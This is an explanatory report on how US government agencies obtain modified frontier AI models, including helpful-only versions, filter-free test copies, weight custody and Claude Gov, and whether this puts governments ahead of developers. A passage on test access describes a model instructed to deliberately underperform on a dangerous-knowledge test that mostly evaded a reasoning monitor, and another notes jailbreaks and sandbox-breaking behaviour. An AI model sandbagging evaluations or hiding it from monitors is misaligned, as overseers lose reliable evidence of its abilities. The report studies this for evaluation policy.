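# Government access to modified frontier AI models, and whether it puts governments ahead of the developers

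## What is a modified frontier model, and what would count as being ahead?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The small number of companies that train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called developers. Governments, especially the US government, also use frontier models, often in versions that the public does not get. They receive some versions weeks before release. Some lack the safeguards that stop the public version from helping with dangerous requests, and some have had extra training for intelligence or military work. A modified model is any version that differs from the public one because of further training or because its safeguards are weaker or absent.

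Some people outside the AI industry believe that the US government has secret models more powerful than the companies' own, while people who work in AI mostly think the developers have the strongest models. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing having a less restricted model with being ahead of the company that made it. An official may well use a model that ordinary customers cannot buy, and it may answer questions that the public version refuses. But the developer built that model, had it first, and may since have trained a better one.

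### How a frontier model is made

Developers begin with pre-training. They feed a very large neural network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's internal connections whenever the output is wrong. These strengths are stored as numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to behave. Developers also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which are the earliest versions an outsider could receive.

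Post-training comes next. It consists largely of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour or improve it at certain tasks. Some post-training makes the model useful by teaching it to follow instructions and by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and code. Other post-training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. If the developer does the first kind and leaves out the second, the result is a helpful-only model. According to the same report, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used. A helpful-only model can benefit from both.

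Fine-tuning for a mission also counts as modification, although it can start from almost any stage of development, including the base model, a helpful-only model or the finished product. A hospital group might fine-tune a model on X-ray images, and an intelligence agency might use intercepted messages.

In the last stage before release, the developer builds a system around the model. This includes a user interface, tools such as web search, software that lets the model carry out long tasks, and usually one or more classifiers. A classifier is a program, separate from the model, that inspects requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The developer can therefore switch it off for one customer without changing the model's weights.

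Anthropic sells its strongest models in versions with different restrictions. In June 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. Anthropic lifted some of these blocks in Mythos 5.

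Most developers use safeguards at several stages so that one can fail without the whole defence failing, an approach the *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) describes as defence-in-depth. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says the company trained the model on demonstrations of correct refusals, put a reminder of its safety policy before every API request, and filtered user input. "Safeguards removed" is therefore ambiguous. A model with only its filters removed may still refuse because refusal is trained into its weights, and if the filters remain on a helpful-only model, they may block a request before it reaches the model.

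### Six things that "access" can mean

A capability lead means having, at a given date, a system that can do more than the best system anyone else has, including the developer. The comparison covers the whole system, not just the model's weights, because two organisations with identical weights can get different results from them. Better prompts, better tools, more computing time or some fine-tuning may bring out abilities that a casual user never sees. Researchers call this work elicitation.

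Governments can have at least six kinds of access, and having one does not guarantee the others. Three of them (early access, reduced safeguards and custody of the weights) cannot by themselves put a government ahead of the developer.

Early access means using a model before its general release. The UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tested pre-release snapshots of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 (2026) set up a voluntary scheme for covered frontier models, meaning models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop the tests behind that threshold. The government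 can then have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to trusted partners, selected organisations outside government. This gives the government a head start on those partners and the public, but not on the developer, whose staff had the model first.

Reducing a model's safeguards changes what a user can get out of it, but how much depends heavily on the subject. The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. Anthropic reported that its classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, and that in the rest the model performed in effect as well as Mythos 5. On the offensive hacking tasks that the classifiers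 cover, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress. So a government with the unrestricted version gains a great deal when it asks for a working exploit, but nothing when it asks for a summary of a treaty. The developer, however, can run its own model without the classifiers whenever it likes.

Removing a model's safeguards does not turn it into a more capable model. In an Anthropic test on 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled found 81.3% of them, while the more capable Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

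A government has custody of a model's weights when it keeps a copy on machines it controls. Deep technical access does not require custody. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside testers' access into levels. At the lowest level, testers can only send requests and read answers, though the model may be a helpful-only version or have its classifiers off. At higher levels, they can fine-tune the model or look at its internal calculations, and they can do much of this through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers. With custody, the developer cannot watch the government's requests, withdraw the model or change it without notice. But the copy is exactly as capable as the original when it arrives, and it does not improve when the developer trains a new model.

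The remaining three could amount to a lead, though two of them only under fairly narrow conditions.

Fine-tuning a model for a mission can give it abilities that the developer's own version lacks. If a signals-intelligence agency trained a strong model on a large private collection of software flaws, the result might be better at finding flaws of that type than any other system, including whatever the developer uses internally. That would be a real capability lead in one line of work. It would depend on the agency having data or expertise that the company does not, and it could disappear if the next general model did the same job better without special training.

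A government with exclusive use of a model is ahead of everyone it excludes. To be ahead of everyone, it would have to exclude the developer too, and the developer would need to have nothing better. The US government took a step toward this kind of exclusion in June 2026. *Under the Radar*, a paper published that summer by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, recounts that the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from all foreign persons, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all customers. The department lifted the controls in stages before the end of the month. Even at their strictest, the controls did not bar Anthropic's American staff, and the reported text of the order named only those two models and no successors.

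The last of the six is the ability to train a comparable model. It requires the chips, data, money and specialists needed for the first stage of development, and it is the only one that does not depend on what a company chooses to hand over. A government with this ability could take the lead in all areas and renew it with each generation of models. Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, is a cheaper way to produce a strong model, but it needs a stronger one to learn from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that it therefore cannot directly advance the state of the art.

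### Ahead of whom?

When people say that a government is ahead in AI, they may be comparing it with the public, the developers or other countries, and it can be ahead of one but not another at the same time.

Outsiders are most likely to get the comparison with developers wrong, because it involves internal models, which a company has trained and uses itself but has not released. Release takes time because engineers have to train the model to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it at tasks that customers care about. The America First Policy Institute estimated that in early 2026 the leading companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier. It also argued that the executive order's early-access scheme applies only to models that a company plans to release, so a model meant purely for internal use could fall outside it.

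An invented example shows how the comparisons can give different answers. A developer trains a model called Heron and then a stronger one called Ibis. The last three columns show the best model each group can use from each date.

| Date | Event | Public | Government | Developer's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Heron finishes training | Older model | Older model | Heron |
| 10 April | Government testers receive Heron with its classifiers off | Older model | Heron, unfiltered | Heron, unfiltered |
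| 1 May | Ibis finishes training | Older model | Heron, unfiltered | Ibis |
| 10 May | The developer releases Heron with classifiers on | Heron, filtered | Heron, unfiltered | Ibis |

The government is ahead of the public from 10 April to 10 May, and after that only on the subjects that the classifiers block. It is behind the developer for the first 40 days, level for the next three weeks, and behind again from 1 May. An official could truthfully say on 5 May that "we have a model stronger than anything you can buy", but this would not mean that the government had overtaken the industry.

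Anthropic's releases in the autumn of 2026 followed much the same pattern. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, examined the company's internal research that year and described three unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026): Model 2, which finished training in July; Model 3, in August to September; and Model 4, in September to October. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations and the same underlying model, with stricter safeguards, to the public as Fable 5.2. UK AISI, METR and another outside group had tested the underlying model beforehand. UK AISI had therefore used the model before the public could, but by the time Fable 5.2 was released, Anthropic had already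 trained Model 4.

Mowshowitz also notes that the early version METR tested was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, a complication the Heron table leaves out. The "same model" may therefore differ before and after release, and a tester with an early copy could have a slightly better version than the public, at least for some tasks.

A comparison between countries covers what each government and the companies on its territory can use. By that measure, the United States could be well ahead of a rival even if every federal agency were using an older model, because American companies would still have the newer ones. An ally can also be behind by this measure. In September 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, only selected US organisations could use Claude Mythos 5.1, and the British institute did not get to test it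 before launch. Two months later, the institute did test the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release.

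## How do US government testers obtain models with safeguards reduced or removed?

Developers agree to supply US government testers with versions of their models that have weaker safeguards. They do so under agreements that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has had with individual companies since 2024. Executive Order 14409 added another route in the summer of 2026. It gives the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role and mostly concerns how early the government sees a model.

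### Why a refusal gets in the way of a test

If a model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, the tester cannot tell whether it could have answered correctly. This matters because an attacker may find a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the refusal training, and a thief who took the weights could fine-tune the model to stop refusing. To learn what a determined attacker might eventually get out of the model, a tester has to measure what it can do when it does not refuse.

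Refusals can greatly lower a model's test score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon. Astra answered 63% correctly, well below the experts' 80%, but it had refused many of the questions or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose by 16 questions to 90%, which is higher than the experts' score.

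OpenAI's correction gives an upper bound, since Astra would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra before release, excludes refused questions from its score. On a set of SecureBio's virology questions, OpenAI reported 56% without its correction and 63% with it. SecureBio got 58% by its own method, though it tested a pre-release copy of the model. Both methods rely on guesses about how Astra would have answered the questions it refused. With a helpful-only model, testers can see the answers and mark them.

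A helpful-only model is still an imperfect stand-in for the public one, because it was trained differently and its scores can differ for reasons unrelated to refusal. OpenAI asked both versions of Astra to predict how mutations would affect a human protein's function. The helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. On a task about which bat coronaviruses could enter which mammals' cells, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, at 0.45 against 0.42.

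OpenAI made the helpful-only version for its own safety tests. A developer that already has such a version can give the government a copy, or remote access to one, without building anything new. The obstacles are mostly trust and security.

### The CAISI agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The Biden administration had created the institute the year before. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, it focused in those years on developing AI tests, definitions and voluntary safety standards.

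The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation in the name of national security. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, however, its main job stayed largely the same, and it still tested frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI the lead in assessing models that bear on national security. OpenAI and Anthropic later renegotiated their agreements with CAISI to fit the plan.

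On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, while the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos were alarming officials in Washington. Tom's Hardware described the five companies that now had agreements as all of the major US frontier developers, although Meta was not among them.

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, outlined the terms, which let CAISI test models before release, assess them afterwards and do other research with the companies. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that the developers had still not released. NIST's statement that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards is the best public evidence that the practice is routine. But NIST did not say how many evaluations used such versions, which companies supplied them, or whether "removed" means switched-off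 filters or a helpful-only model.

The agreements also support testing in classified settings. NIST gave no reason, but a likely one is that officials could not type secret questions into a company's ordinary interface. Some of the most informative questions are secret, such as those about weapon designs or about software flaws that the government has not disclosed.

Evaluators from across the government, not only Commerce Department staff, may use the models. They regularly give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. An expert from another agency could therefore work with a less restricted model during an evaluation, even if that agency had no contract for it. This access is for testing and does not by itself let the expert's agency use the model in its operations.

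The companies get something in return. Microsoft said in a statement quoted by Reuters that it would work with government scientists to probe models for "unexpected behaviours" and build shared datasets and testing procedures. NIST also said it expected information sharing to lead to voluntary product improvements.

This access depends on developers' cooperation. Tom's Hardware reported in May that CAISI had no permanent basis in law, and that lawmakers had drafted bills to give it one but had passed none. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lasted four days as CAISI's director before the administration pushed him out, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic. Yet Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement while it was fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to label the company a supply chain risk, so at least in that case, a serious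 dispute with one part of the government did not end testing by another.

### What section 3 of Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. The framework in section 3 provides for "access to covered frontier models" without specifying whether the safeguards are on or off, so a developer could comply by supplying the version it intends to sell. Officials who want a helpful-only model have to ask for one under the framework or rely on CAISI's agreements.

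Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a test and a voluntary framework. They had to consult the Commerce Secretary, who was to act through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. NIST thus has a smaller formal role in the new scheme than the NSA, although CAISI already had the agreements and the experience.

The test is classified, but officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The test measures only cyber abilities, so biological and chemical abilities do not count towards the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA director designates covered frontier models after consulting several others, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

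While a model is still in development, a participating developer can ask whether it qualifies. If it does, the developer can offer the government early access. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that this period is at most 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

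The developer and the government choose the partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and another part of the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get better cyber tools. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that moves such as letting officials help choose partners could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported.

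In return, the order subjects government access to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Developers have good reason to want these protections. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack, and that testers with deeper access may be able to work out a model's size and design from its outputs. Someone who tests for several companies may also unintentionally carry one company's know-how to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest remedies mostly borrowed from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of who used the system, and access limited to what each person's job requires.

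The last part of section 3 bars officials from treating the section as authority to require licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. As Tech Times explains, the scheme gives the government no power to approve or block a launch. But the bar applies only to "this section", so the government keeps its other legal powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

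Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from this that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". The Center is an advocacy organisation and a critic of the administration, but the launch of GPT-5.6 also supports its argument. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". In July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly. The episode is good evidence of pressure on developers, but weaker evidence that a company would be penalised for declining a review, because OpenAI agreed to the request and the export controls applied to models that Anthropic had already released.

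### How the framework has worked since August

The administration had finished the framework by early August, an official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with invited companies. Only a handful were invited, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The text was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether it would prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings.

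Accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describe a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. That sounds broader than the order's cyber threshold, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks".

During the review period, the framework limits employees' access to the model and calls for detailed logs of who uses it. Axios did not specify whose employees, though the logging suggests the government's. The framework also calls for storing models in high-security environments. Reviewers may have custody of the weights if those environments belong to the government, but may only have remote access to a model that stays at the company if they belong to the developer. Officials from several offices take part in the review, so no single agency controls it.

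The White House also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. This keeps reviewers from spending weeks on a version that the developer then changes. But a nearly finished model has already had its refusal training, so reviewers would also need a helpful-only version to find the abilities that refusals hide.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are exempt from the US tests. The exemption covers Chinese models too, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended a flexible scheme and said a formal regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. The exemption may not last, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were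 considering whether to include open models.

Once an open-weight model is released, the exemption hinders testers fairly little. They can download the weights, fine-tune the refusals away and run whatever tests they like without asking the developer. But they lose the chance to examine the model before release, which matters for open-weight models because a developer that learns of a dangerous ability afterward cannot recall the copies.

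OpenAI's Astra is the clearest public example of a closed model going through the review. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber ability under its own safety rules. This means that, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. Before the launch, OpenAI said it would test the model with government agencies and selected safety organisations, and recommend security controls to outside testers running the riskier evaluations.

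Altman later confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra. "But we of course did it," he said of the voluntary process, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the standard testing process and said the government had not asked for any changes. The commentary also expresses doubt that the government's testers understood what they were looking at. When a review ends without requested changes, the safeguards may have been good enough, or the tests may have missed something.

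Neither executive, as quoted, said how long the government had Astra or whether it received a version without safeguards. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, exactly 30 days after the White House meeting where companies went through the finished framework. A full 30-day review would have had to start by the day of that meeting, so the review was probably either shorter than 30 days or already under way by then.

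### What each kind of access lets a tester conclude

Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time to test it as separate. A tester can have a model with no safeguards and still know little about how the developer built it, or have only a few days to use it. The table summarises what they say about access to the model and adds some consequences.

| What the tester can use | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
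|---|---|---|
| Only the released product | What an ordinary customer can get | Safeguards may hide abilities, and any harm may already have begun |
| The protected model before release | Obvious dangers and jailbreaks, in time to act on them | Refusals and filters still hide some answers |
| The model with classifiers off | How much of the protection comes from the filters | The model may still refuse |
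| A helpful-only version | Roughly how much help an attacker could get if the refusals failed | Better prompts or more training might bring out more |
| The model's raw written reasoning | Whether a poor answer reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance | The written reasoning may leave things out |
| Fine-tuning and the probabilities of possible answers | A firmer upper limit on ability, with less random error | Some behaviour may show only in the internal calculations |
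| The full internal calculations | Hidden abilities or behaviour that questioning alone misses | Whether the tester has found everything |

Charnock and colleagues class the helpful-only version, the raw reasoning and the switched-off classifiers as "black-box" access, because the tester still only sends requests and reads what comes back. Fine-tuning and answer probabilities are "grey-box" access, and the full internal calculations are "white-box". The authors combine these with different amounts of information into three access levels:

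- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. They think it may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. It suits cases in which the decision to release depends on the results.

Raw reasoning may now be less informative than that scheme assumes. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra was following instructions, so this does not show that it hides abilities of its own accord, but a tester who sees no sign of holding back in the reasoning should be less reassured than with older models.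 Some testers do not reliably see even a summary of the reasoning. UK AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

Background information helps a tester interpret a low score. A developer can disclose which dangerous subjects its training data included, what tools the finished product will have, and how the model did on the company's own tests. Charnock and colleagues describe a very small disclosure by OpenAI, which assured METR, an independent testing organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Full test reports and transcripts would have let METR check this itself, and might have shown whether a poor result came from a real limit in the model or from a badly designed test.

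Testers need time to build new tests and repeat the ones that go wrong. With three weeks or less, they can often find only obvious problems. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside testers of two Claude models in 2025 had about a week. The order's 30 days include 20 to 22 weekdays, so a government reviewer would need nearly the whole period to meet the European standard.

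According to the public record, CAISI has at least black-box access. NIST's description of reduced or removed safeguards fits several rows of the table. "Reduced" could mean a model like Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted form of Fable 5.1 that Anthropic offers to vetted users, and "removed" could mean a helpful-only version made for testing.

System cards can be much more specific about outside testers. OpenAI says SecureBio received a pre-release copy of Astra, a version that was helpful-only for biology, and two versions with safeguards. SecureBio ran its capability tests with the classifiers off. These models let it measure both Astra's capabilities and how well the safeguards limited them.

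CAISI may well have had as much access or more, although NIST mentioned neither fine-tuning nor access to internal calculations when it announced the agreements. There is good evidence that CAISI receives less restricted models, but not yet that it can retrain them or study their inner workings.

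## How do intelligence and military agencies obtain versions for their own use?

CAISI borrows models to test their capabilities. Intelligence analysts and weapons scientists need models for daily work, often with secret documents, and get them under different contracts.

A test usually lasts days or weeks, and a small group of evaluators runs it under a research agreement. For operational use, agencies normally buy access from the developer or from a company that hosts its models. That access lasts as long as the contract and can extend to thousands of employees. An analyst who reads intercepted messages rarely needs the helpful-only version that a tester wants. She needs a model that will summarise a document marked "secret", understands the messages' dialect, and runs on a network that is allowed to carry the document. An operational version may therefore keep most of the safeguards that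 testers want removed.

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive US networks, has a part in the review scheme under Executive Order 14409 and also wants models for its own work. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an industry event in August 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. He did not name the models the agency uses or say whether it had received an unreleased one. As Defense One points out, "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy in a government environment, or receiving a model for security testing. The review framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA may use a model in its operations after reviewing it.

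### Where the model runs

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the model as a service. It keeps the weights on its own servers, or on those of a cloud company it pays, and government employees send requests remotely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached federal customers this way in August 2026, a month after its public release, through a service approved under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud products. The developer can update the model or switch it off, and the contract determines how much of the government's data the developer may view or keep.

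The Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models on secure servers for drafting documents and analysing files. Officials told the journalist Erik German that more than a million people had signed on since its launch in December 2025 (*These startups are racing to make AI safe*, 2026). As of April 2026, users could use it only for unclassified work.

Secret work requires separate networks, so a developer can supply a copy of its model to run in a cloud company's data centres that meet the government's rules for classified information. Anthropic's Claude got onto the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Amazon Web Services, which provided the cloud, and Palantir, a data-analysis company that provided the software platform. The developer probably sees much less than it does with public customers, because its ordinary staff cannot log in to a classified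 network. Updates are also harder, because someone has to bring the new version onto the network and get it approved.

An agency can go further and run the model on its own hardware. The best-documented example is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons lab in New Mexico. In January 2025 OpenAI announced, in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, that it would work with Microsoft to put "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, a supercomputer at the lab. The o-series models work through a problem in writing before they answer. In May an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), the only source for the briefcases. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that o3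 was running on Venado, which by then was on a classified network. The lab also said that researchers from two other nuclear weapons labs, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, shared the machine.

The lab's computers have no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI presumably cannot monitor requests or withdraw the model remotely. OpenAI still kept some influence by agreement. It said the nuclear security work would involve "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances.

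Holding o3's weights did not give the nuclear laboratories earlier access than the public, because OpenAI had released the model to paying customers in April 2025, the month before the delivery. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has said that this copy had weaker safeguards or extra training. Vox describes records from more than 1,000 US nuclear tests as training data for AI, but does not say that anyone retrained o3 on them. The Los Alamos case is therefore good evidence that a government laboratory has held a leading developer's weights, but not that it has a modified model.

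Moving the Venado supercomputer to the secure network also cut off several scientific projects that used it. Partly for that reason, the lab planned two new AI supercomputers for the summer of 2026, one for weapons research and one for less secret science.

### Adding secret information

An agency can use a model on secret documents without changing the model's weights, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. As German describes it, contractors first convert the agency's files into searchable text and store it in a library indexed by meaning. When an analyst types a question, software searches the part of the library she is cleared to read. It passes the relevant passages to a commercial model on a secure server, and the model uses them to write an answer. Many systems then delete the exchange.

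Retrieval preserves the need-to-know rule, under which intelligence officers see only the secrets their work requires. An analyst who covers Iraq cannot extract the names of informants in China, because those names are not in the files the model can search for her and were not in its training data. The approach is already common. Ask Sage, a company whose software lets officials use commercial models to ask questions about their restricted files, had subscriptions from 14,000 teams across 27 US agencies when German wrote. Some of what outsiders imagine to be secret government AI may therefore be an ordinary commercial model with access to secret documents.

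Fine-tuning on the documents would store some of their contents in the model's weights. The model might use an agency's vocabulary more fluently and find connections that a search would miss, but anyone allowed to question it might also extract secrets they aren't cleared to see. "Feed it enough, it knows too much," Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told German, adding that a model given too little cannot do its job. A report that the Pentagon was discussing training models on secret data drew immediate criticism. Agencies could avoid part of the problem by fine-tuning for skills, such as reading a dialect or a report format, and using retrieval to supply the facts.

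Retrieval and fine-tuning can each be used with any of the hosting arrangements. Most of the contracts are secret, so the table shows what each arrangement normally allows, though individual contracts may differ.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see the use | Who can change or withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service run by the company | The developer or its cloud supplier | The agency, and the developer as far as the contract allows | The developer, within the contract |
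| Copy in a classified cloud | Usually the cloud company, on approved machines | The agency and cleared contractors | The developer supplies new versions; the agency and the cloud company control what runs |
| Copy on government hardware | The government | The government, and cleared company staff if it admits them | The government; the developer can offer a new copy or end the agreement |
| Retrieval from secret documents | Whoever held them before | Whoever can see the use of the underlying model | The same parties as before; the agency can also change the documents at any time |
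| Fine-tuning on government data | Whoever hosts the new version | Whoever can see the use on that host | Whoever controls the new version; a newer base model needs the training again |

Defense One reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, during the export-control dispute. This suggests that those offices did not have a copy they could keep running on their own authority.

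### Claude Gov

Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a custom set of models for US national security customers, in June 2025. It said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using the models and that only people working in classified environments could get access. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models could operate in top-secret settings (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*). Government customers could previously use two standard models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud.

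The company said it had built the new models from customers' feedback and listed four improvements:

- They handled classified material better, because they refused less often.
- They had a better grasp of documents from intelligence and defence work.
- They were more proficient in languages and dialects important to national security.
- They were better at interpreting complex cybersecurity data for intelligence analysts.

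Anthropic did not explain which Claude models it had started from or how it had changed them, though better knowledge of dialects suggests fine-tuning. It also published no scores with the announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement was large.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov said the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". A public model may treat a page with secrecy markings as a leak and decline to summarise it, which makes it useless to someone whose job is reading such pages. The announcement did not mention fewer refusals on other subjects, such as biological weapons. Claude Gov is a modified model, but there is no public evidence that it is a helpful-only one.

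Anthropic also said that Claude Gov had gone through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models. That is some reassurance, but outsiders cannot tell from it how the results compared, or whether the company added tests for mistakes that matter especially in intelligence work, such as misreading an intercepted message.

Anthropic's Usage Policy governs what customers may do with a model, which is separate from what the model will answer. The company began writing exceptions to the policy for selected agencies before it introduced Claude Gov. *Expanding access to Claude for government* gives examples of the foreign intelligence analysis Anthropic would allow, if legally authorised: combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity.

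The March 2026 version of *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* still gave foreign intelligence analysis as the only example of a permitted exception. It kept the bans on disinformation campaigns, designing or using weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. Before agreeing to an exception, Anthropic considers whether the model suits the task, the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to the company, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has.

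The exceptions also applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a category in Anthropic's safety policy for models that do not need its stricter protections. Anthropic had put Claude Opus 4, then its strongest model, at the next level up in May 2025, so the published exceptions did not cover it.

Anthropic was considering wider permissions by October 2025. One person familiar with the plans told Axios that the company intended to let customers such as the Pentagon use Claude Gov in cyber operations with a human in the loop. These customers were then using Claude only for tasks such as analysing cyber threats. Under the plans, the models would also make recommendations about foreign intelligence, not just analyse it, and produce war games and training materials. Agencies would get isolated environments to test future uses. Anthropic did not comment, and the March 2026 exceptions do not mention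 these plans. Individual contracts may go further than the published page, since Anthropic negotiates terms with each government customer.

### The Pentagon's agreements with other companies

Until early 2026, Claude was one of the few large language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks, where it was part of Maven, Palantir's military software. After the dispute over permitted uses, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Oracle joined a few hours later, so some accounts list seven companies and others eight.

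The agreements cover two kinds of network, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Impact Level 6 networks handle secret data, and Impact Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or how much it was paying. So the announcement shows the companies had approval, but not that all their models were running on classified networks in May.

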